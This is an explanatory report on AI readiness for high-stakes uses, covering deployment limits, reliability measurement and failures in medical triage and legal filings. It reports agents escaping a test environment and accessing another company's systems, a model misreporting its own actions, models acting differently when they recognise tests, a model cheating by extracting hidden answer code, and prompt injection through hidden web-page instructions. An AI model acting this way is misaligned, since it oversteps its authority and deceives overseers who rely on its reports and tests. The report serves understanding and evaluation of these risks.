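# Why AI models may not be ready for some high-stakes uses, and how developers justify limits on deployment

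## What have AI developers said their models are not ready for?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models sell them widely but also say publicly that the models are not ready for certain tasks. One much-quoted example is a post that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote to his staff on 2 March 2026 about a new contract with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he later shared the post on X.

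Altman wrote in a post that there are "many things the technology just isn't ready for" and many areas where "we don't yet understand the trade-offs required for safety". He said OpenAI would work through these slowly with the Pentagon, using "technical safeguards and other methods". Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes the passage in context. Altman did not list the things or the areas. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Is Realizing He Made a Gigantic Mistake* pointed out that the post did not even mention autonomous weapons, one of the two subjects of the dispute that led to the contract.

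That quarrel was between the department and Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the Claude models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had until then been the only large commercial AI developer with models approved for Pentagon use. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks collapsed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's services. Within hours, OpenAI had a deal to supply models for classified military systems.

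OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon was badly received. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*), and Tangermann reported that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a day. Altman wrote his post mainly in response to this reaction. He admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and announced extra wording against the surveillance of Americans. His sentence about readiness was an aside, and he cited no test or measurement for it, so it is better read as an admission than as a technical finding.

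Sam Altman's other statements from those days suggest what he may have meant. In a memo written before the deal and quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he said he wanted a contract covering any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) ruled out both, along with high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Altman's wording combines a legal objection ("unlawful") with a technical one ("unsuited to cloud deployments"), and understanding what "not ready" means requires separating the two kinds.

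### Some basic terms

A model is the program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text and other data so that it can answer questions or write computer code. The models in these disputes are general-purpose, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines as able to do a wide range of tasks in different contexts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

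An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. For example, it can cancel an order rather than just explain how, as a chatbot would. An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions, tools and data that the person or company using it has permitted for the task.

A high-stakes use is one where an error can seriously harm a person's life, health, liberty, money or rights, or harm many people at once. Setting a dose of medicine and deciding who gets bail are high-stakes uses, but suggesting a recipe normally isn't.

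A deployment limit is any restriction that a developer sets on who may use a model, for what, or with which functions. Many limits appear in the developer's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do. A written rule cannot stop anyone by itself, so developers also build limits into how they supply a model. OpenAI, for example, serves the Department of War only from the cloud, where the company can run its own filters, and does not put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field. Asked on X about OpenAI's deal with the department, Sam Altman said that if he had to choose, he would "rather rely on technical safeguards" than on documents (Slashdot, *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*).

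Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. People often use the word more broadly, to mean the agreement of AI systems with human values in general. The narrower sense is enough for most questions about deployment, since it covers whether the model does what people asked and stops where they told it to stop.

### Four reasons for a limit

The most familiar reason is that the model fails at the task. For example, it might fluently tell someone that two medicines are safe together when the combination is dangerous. Cybernews' opinion piece *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* describes hypothetical wrong cancer diagnoses and fatal drug interactions that arise from "hallucinated" medical charts (hallucinations are made-up statements that a model presents as fact). These cases aren't evidence of how often such errors happen, but they show why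 a model that answers nearly every medical question correctly can still be unfit for the job if its rare mistakes kill people.

A developer may also hold a model back because it is good at something dangerous. Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities, flaws that an intruder can exploit, in widely used software. The skill that lets a defender find and repair a flaw also lets a criminal find it and break in. Keegan reports in *OpenAI’s Altman* that Anthropic therefore gave the full version only to a small group of trusted partners.

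Some models also act beyond their authorised scope. During a test in 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their controlled environment, found one another, coordinated, and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI platform company. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. Later that year, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model in its Astra family. Playtech's *Sam Altman spune că lumea trebuie să accepte și efectele negative* reported that internal tests had found problems with how the model respected users' limits, with the authorisation of its actions, and with how it reported what it had done. Poor reporting makes the other two problems worse, because users may never learn that an agent overstepped.

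Such cases differ from failure at the task, because an agent can complete its task perfectly and still do something nobody permitted along the way. The Hugging Face episode combined overstepping with dangerous skill, because agents that were bad at breaking into computer systems could also have left their test environment, but with much less harm.

These three reasons are technical. The remaining reason is moral or legal, since a use can be wrong or unlawful even if the model works flawlessly. The Free Press Journal quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejecting mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values". Altman's post raised a legal objection, saying he would rather go to jail than follow an order he believed to be unconstitutional, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. The moral and legal objections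 don't always cover the same uses. Keegan notes that anyone, including the government, can buy large amounts of sensitive personal data and use it for surveillance without a warrant. Amodei's objection would give a developer grounds to refuse that use, but a policy of refusing only unlawful uses would not.

### What happens to each reason as models improve

"Not ready" suggests that a model will be ready later. This is about right when the reason for a limit is that the model fails at the task, because a reliable enough model would remove that reason. There is some sign of progress. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a summary of a large scientific review, reports that hallucinations are becoming less common. However, it gives no figure, and a hospital cannot tell from a general trend whether a particular model is safe for a particular job.

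The same summary describes AI systems that can discover exploitable software flaws, and an AI agent that placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. Unreliability was becoming a weaker reason for limits while the risk of cyberattacks was becoming a stronger one, partly because a model that makes fewer mistakes in ordinary programming will probably make fewer in an attack. A developer can therefore truthfully say both that its new model is ready for work its predecessor could not do and that it is too dangerous to release in full.

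Overstepping is harder to predict. Better models may interpret instructions more accurately and so follow more of them, but they can also do more damage when they don't, and they have more ways around an obstacle. Altman seems to think this is the problem that now limits how fast OpenAI can move. He told Axios in September 2026 that he expected the company to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", and a month later, in the interview that Mint covered, he said that no lab had solved alignment. These remarks are more specific than the March post about what is missing.

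Improving a model's performance does not answer the objection that a use is wrong in itself, and it makes surveillance worse. Amodei worried that powerful AI can assemble scattered records, such as location data and browsing history, into a full portrait of anybody's life. A less capable model would do this poorly. Saying the technology "isn't ready for" mass surveillance would be misleading, because it implies that the next release might make it acceptable.

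A developer that defends a limit only by saying the model is unreliable has more or less promised to lift the limit once the model becomes reliable. If its real objection was moral, it will then need a new argument, and its customers will have reason to feel misled. For many uses, several of these reasons apply at once, and if a developer gives only the most convenient one, outsiders can't tell how long the limit will last.

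Developers also give some reasons more weight than others. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, and that he would not give up broad access in exchange for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams (The Business Times, *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*). According to Playtech's account of the interview, he would not accept catastrophes, including a serious loss of control over very advanced systems. Someone who agreed with him on every technical fact could still rank misuse and loss of control differently, so a declaration of readiness always includes a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

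### A claim about a task, a system and a date

Whether a model is ready depends on what it is used for. The same model may be fit to tidy up a doctor's notes but not to choose the treatment. A claim about readiness also has to specify the model's safeguards and setting, since a model may be ready to run on a company's own servers under constant monitoring but not on a device that the company cannot see.

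A developer's claim that its models are not ready also goes out of date. When OpenAI announced its military contract, it said it had earlier stayed out of classified work because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". By the end of February 2026 it evidently felt that they were. The company listed its new arrangements, such as cloud-only supply and security-cleared OpenAI staff, but it published no test that the old arrangements would have failed and the new ones passed. Altman said OpenAI had rushed the contract in an attempt to calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies. An outsider cannot tell from this how much of OpenAI's decision was due to changes in its safeguards and how much to changes in circumstances.

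Amodei's statement on weapons is more specific. In the text Anthropic published, he wrote that frontier systems "today" are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the company had offered to work with the department on research to improve their reliability. He identifies the task, the class of systems, the date and the shortcoming, and at least suggests that better reliability could end the limit. He does not say how reliable the systems would need to be or who would measure it.

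To be useful, a developer's statement that a model is not ready should explain what would end the limit, which depends on the reason for it. If the model fails at the task, the developer can name the tests it must pass and the error rate it must reach. If the model has a dangerous skill, higher scores will not help, but repaired software or safeguards that withstand attempts to get round them could end the limit. If an agent oversteps, the evidence has to come from its conduct. According to AAP's summary, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. If the objection is to the use itself, test results are not relevant.

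OpenAI has since adopted a format that pushes developers towards this kind of precision. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reported in September 2026 that the company now prepares a safety case before certain training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI's safety cases cover building models, so a hospital or an army would need another for its own use. But a safety case gives critics specific claims to dispute, which Altman's sentence in March did not.

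## What would make a model reliable enough, and how could anyone show it?

The scores developers publish at launch rarely show whether a model's error rate is low enough to lift a limit on its use. Most measure capability, which is what a model can do at its best or on average. People who want to use the model for high-stakes work need to know its reliability, which is how dependably it does what its users require, without severe failures, over repeated runs and changing conditions.

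Two systems with the same average can differ a lot in reliability, even if each completes 90 per cent of a set of tasks. System A might solve the same 90 per cent every time and always fail the rest, while System B has a 90 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. Researchers distinguish such cases with a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. System A's pass^8 is still 90 per cent, while System B's is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. A company could find out which tasks System A fails and give those to a person. It can't do that with System B, which could fail on any task.

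The similar-looking measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. System B scores almost 100 per cent on pass@8. The measure suits a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep the one that works, but not an airline whose agent handles each customer's refund once.

Developers sometimes publish the stricter kind of figure. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5 per cent of the questions on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports. That figure alone is consistent with an average score anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if the model behaves like System A, to about 91 per cent, if it behaves like System B. A buyer needs both the average and the all-attempts figure to know which kind of system they are getting.

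Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing a 100-step task (0.99^100), if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Users need more from a model than being right every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper defines twelve metrics and applies them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

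The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker who issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found mistakes in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it.

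An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when nothing has changed. The outcome score for each task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent solves it, and the scores are averaged over all tasks. System A would score 1 and System B 0.64. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from capability. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to pick the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways.

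Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by dividing a model's accuracy under some disturbance by its ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. They made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, changed the format of data, and reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Most models handled the failing tools and new formats well, although these tests covered only some of what agents meet in practice. Many still had trouble with rewording. With some models, a customer who writes "end my plan" may not get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription".

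Predictability is whether a user can tell in advance when the agent will fail. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80 per cent of the tasks where it reports 80 per cent confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. But an agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task, and is right on 70 per cent of them, is perfectly calibrated and gives no help in choosing which answers to check. The user also needs discrimination, meaning that the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Poor discrimination undermines any plan to let an agent handle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

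The safety dimension covers only how often an agent breaks the rules for its task and how much harm results. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. Because the score is an average, it can hide rare but severe harm. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes the worst possible harm in the remaining 1 per cent would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore kept safety out of their overall score and recommend treating it as a hard constraint. They also relied on an AI model to judge the violations, which can itself make mistakes.

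Their main finding is that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in overall reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and the researchers acknowledge that these could be combined in other ways. A point of accuracy and a point of reliability also don't represent the same amount of progress, so the apparent lag in reliability depends partly on the scales used. An early preprint, in circulation from February 2026, contained an error in the outcome consistency calculation that the conference version corrects. The results for the separate dimensions are more useful than the overall result, and they show that calibration and rule-following improved while consistency hardly did.

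Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately from accuracy unless accuracy is perfect, and current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. High accuracy does leave less room for inconsistency. If a model's average accuracy is 99 per cent, its pass^8, the share of tasks it gets right in all eight attempts, cannot be below 92 per cent. That would be reliable enough for drafting emails but not for setting doses of medicine, because as many as 8 per cent of the tasks could still go wrong at least once in eight attempts.

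### Time horizons at 50, 80 and 99 per cent

The most widely quoted measure of progress in agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how difficult a task the model can complete half the time, not that it can work alone for two hours.

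The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50 per cent chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which puts it somewhere between System A and System B.

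METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The horizon at 80 per cent success was much shorter. Blockchain News put it at 3 hours 6 minutes, while Ramez Naam, a technology writer sceptical of such charts, reads it as 4 hours.

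METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. When it announced that set, METR (2026) counted 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the figures for Mythos Preview are no longer its latest. In the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. In one of the new tasks, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

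Even at its 80 per cent horizon, an agent fails one task in five, a rate that would be acceptable in few high-stakes uses. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50 per cent horizon as the half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at success rate p is the 50 per cent horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 99 per cent the multiplier is about 0.0145, which turns a 16-hour horizon into about 14 minutes.

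The 14-minute figure is an extrapolation and is probably too high. For Mythos Preview, the same formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of just over five hours, well above either reported value. The formula also assumes that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the risk rise or fall, and found that it fell for every AI model. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong and that 99 per cent horizons are probably shorter than it implies. An agent that is most at risk of failing near the start of a task does worse on short tasks than a constant rate suggests, but better on very long ones.

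The shape of the curve matters a great deal at 99 per cent, as simple arithmetic shows for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours:

| Assumed curve | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (Ord's original model) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, drawn through the reported 80 per cent value | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| Falling risk (Hamilton's type of curve, at the typical value Ord gives) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

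Ord concluded that the data are insufficient to determine which type of curve is right and that 99 per cent horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80 per cent horizons are sensitive to odd failures on easy tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could drop more steeply.

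These hours can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR has also found that agents do much worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that Google and OpenAI had published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate an 80 per cent horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap between his estimates and METR's comes from whose work is timed, since an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take, but a large gap would remain after accounting for this.

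### How many clean trials would prove it?

Suppose a hospital will accept a system only if it makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 cases. The hospital could run the system on realistic cases and count the dangerous errors. If it finds none, the true rate may still be above zero, but the hospital can work out how high it could plausibly be.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

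Current tests of agents are much smaller. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the 26 clean tasks in τ-bench, for a total of 130 runs per model. A model with no severe violations in those runs could still commit one in up to 2.3 per cent of cases. Even that figure is too optimistic, because five runs of the same task give less evidence than one run each of five different tasks.

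For software that works on text, running 30,000 trials may be practical, but testers also have to determine whether each result was right. An automatic check can verify a sum of money, while checking a treatment plan may take a specialist's time or months of following the patient. Adding more cases that are easy to check doesn't help much if the dangerous errors are in the ones that are hard to check.

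Some industries require failure rates too low for any feasible test to demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of running one system. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They pointed out that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

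Combining several systems could help with this problem, but how much it helps depends on whether they fail independently. If two systems each miss one error in 100, and their misses are independent, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. Butler and Finelli objected that this multiplication requires independence, and that testing for independence would take as long as testing the combined system. Their objection applies especially to AI agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. Asking a second copy of a model to check the first therefore reduces errors much less than the multiplication suggests.

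Many organisations could afford enough testing to support moderate claims about reliability, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 tasks. Stronger claims need a safety case that also draws on other evidence, such as the system's design or barriers that limit the damage from an error.

### Why the results of a test may not hold in real use

The rule of three applies only to the conditions of the test, and nothing in the calculation shows when those conditions have changed. A system that made no dangerous errors with 30,000 English-speaking patients may make many with patients who describe their symptoms in another language. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions.

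Attackers are a harder problem than unfamiliar patients because they look for inputs that make a system fail. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary cases can happen every time if someone knows how to trigger it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an agent to carry out an unauthorised task, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their tests. The AgentDojo benchmark includes them and measures how often they succeed and how much useful work the agent still does. Those figures cover only attacks the benchmark's designers thought of, so they cannot put an upper bound on the failure rate as randomly chosen trials can.

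Test results also go out of date quickly. Pan and colleagues write that evidence may no longer be valid once a developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it draws on. They say the affected parts must then be retested. Developers release new models every few months and adjust them in between. A hospital that spent half a year collecting 30,000 trials without a failure might find that its supplier had withdrawn the model. It could ask the supplier to keep the old version running, but it would then miss the fixes and improvements in the new one.

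Running more trials doesn't help if the model can recognise a test, as some can. If it behaves more carefully when it recognises one, all 30,000 trials will err in the same direction, and the bound will look precise but be wrong. A model may also exploit the test itself. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though its findings were unflattering to the company.

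Developers can gather some of the evidence by continuing to count errors after release, starting with uses where errors do little harm. Real use involves the right conditions and real attackers, and it avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. Developers must also count the tasks that went well. Pan and colleagues complain that reports of AI incidents usually describe a failure but omit how many tasks the system had handled, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Collecting evidence this way exposes people to the failures, so it cannot be the first evidence for a use in which a single error might kill someone.

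### Is the human alternative any better?

If a model makes fewer mistakes than the person who now does the job, holding it back causes avoidable harm, even if its reliability falls far short of 99.99 per cent. On this view, the model should be judged against whatever it would replace.

The objection is strong, because fixed thresholds can hold a model to a higher standard than anyone expects of people. METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length of task at which a model is as reliable as a human, instead of using a fixed success rate. Horizons defined this way have risen much more steeply than METR's.

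Comparing a model with the people now doing the job also makes its reliability easier to prove. If those people make a serious error in 1 per cent of cases, about 300 trials without one would be enough to show that the model does better under the same conditions. Showing that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The comparison requires an accurate measure of the human error rate, and organisations often have only a rough idea of how often their own staff make such errors.

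People and models also fail in different patterns, so which is more reliable can depend on the length of the task. Ord estimates that if a person and a model had the same 50 per cent horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and the model on very short ones. A test of short, tidy questions could therefore favour the model even if the job consists mostly of long tasks. METR's timings are also biased, because its contractors know less about each project than regular staff would. This means a model that beats the contractors may not beat the people it would replace.

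A fair comparison must give the person and the model the same mix of cases, including the awkward ones, and account for how serious their errors are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80 per cent of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Their error rates are equal although the second agent's errors are worse, and a person and a model with equal error rates could differ in the same way.

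A person's mistakes may be caught by others. A nurse may question a doctor's strange prescription, and a pharmacist may refuse to fill it. The model's error rate should therefore be compared with that of the whole system, including any checks that would remain once the model was in place. If a bank already calculates interest with ordinary software that almost never makes a mistake, an AI agent should have to match the software's accuracy, not just a person's. In other cases, such as when someone cannot see a doctor, the realistic alternative is no help at all. A model with a fairly high error rate might still leave that person better off, although false reassurance could also stop them from seeking care elsewhere.

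Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out the effects of scale. A single model serving thousands of clinics could start making the same new mistake in all of them after one update. Thousands of doctors are unlikely to do that at once, although they share some blind spots. A cheap model will also get more use than the person it replaces. Suppose that staff handle 1,000 cases a year and make a harmful error in 1 per cent of them, while a model with half that error rate handles 10,000. The number of people harmed rises from 10 to 50. Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened to the people in the other 9,000 cases without the model.

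## How do current systems fail at consequential work?

Tests of a model on its own leave out the patients, lawyers and live computer systems it interacts with in practice, and some of its worst failures happen in those interactions. The evidence varies a lot in quality. There is a large randomised trial in medicine and a count of court decisions in law, but only simulations for military judgement and mostly accounts of individual incidents for AI agents.

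### Medical advice to the public

A randomised trial in the UK shows how patients can fail to get the right answer from a model that is able to produce it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults medical scenarios to act out as if at home. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

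The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group told to use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

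Information got lost at two points. Users often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. Users then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions users put in their final answers were correct only slightly more often.

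The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The models told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. They also had a second model play the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, and their scores on a scenario had no relationship to how well real people did on it. A developer that tested its medical chatbot only with exams and simulated patients could easily miss the problem.

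The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are also old. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it's unclear whether real users would benefit.

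A more recent study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer product, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but without human users. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses.

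ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. These included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and impending respiratory failure. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reported that it did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It also often overstated urgency, sending about 65 per cent of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026).

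In one case that DHInsights describes, the tool identified signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised the patient to wait, so lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain all of its errors. When the description of a case played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times higher. If that shift would otherwise happen in one case in ten, such an increase would make it happen in more than half. Many people play down their symptoms, so this is a serious weakness in a tool for the public.

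The 52 per cent figure needs some caution because it comes from 60 cases presented many times, only some of which were emergencies. The exam-style format may also have caused errors that would not occur in ordinary conversation, although Bean and colleagues' results suggest that conversation can worsen performance. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the researchers tested the tool at a single point in time and plan to evaluate later versions.

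Some results favour the models. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar triage test on a tool made for physicians. Two of the researchers, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, had also worked on the ChatGPT Health test. OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution. Too much caution causes problems, because unnecessary visits fill up emergency departments, but it's much less dangerous than telling someone with respiratory failure to wait. The result suggests that developers can make language models less likely to miss emergencies.

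Models can also be very good at diagnosis. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models working alone did better on diagnostic problems than doctors, even when the doctors had a model's help. This doesn't contradict their own trial, because diagnostic problems come with the relevant facts already gathered and written down, which is the part that patients in the trial found hard.

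### Invented cases in court filings

Courts provide an unusually public record of AI errors, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions when challenged and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

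Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database in April 2025 to find out whether AI hallucinations in court filings were a real problem. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that the database had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

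The quarterly figures are more informative than the total, which can only grow. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert's article appeared, a little over halfway through that quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

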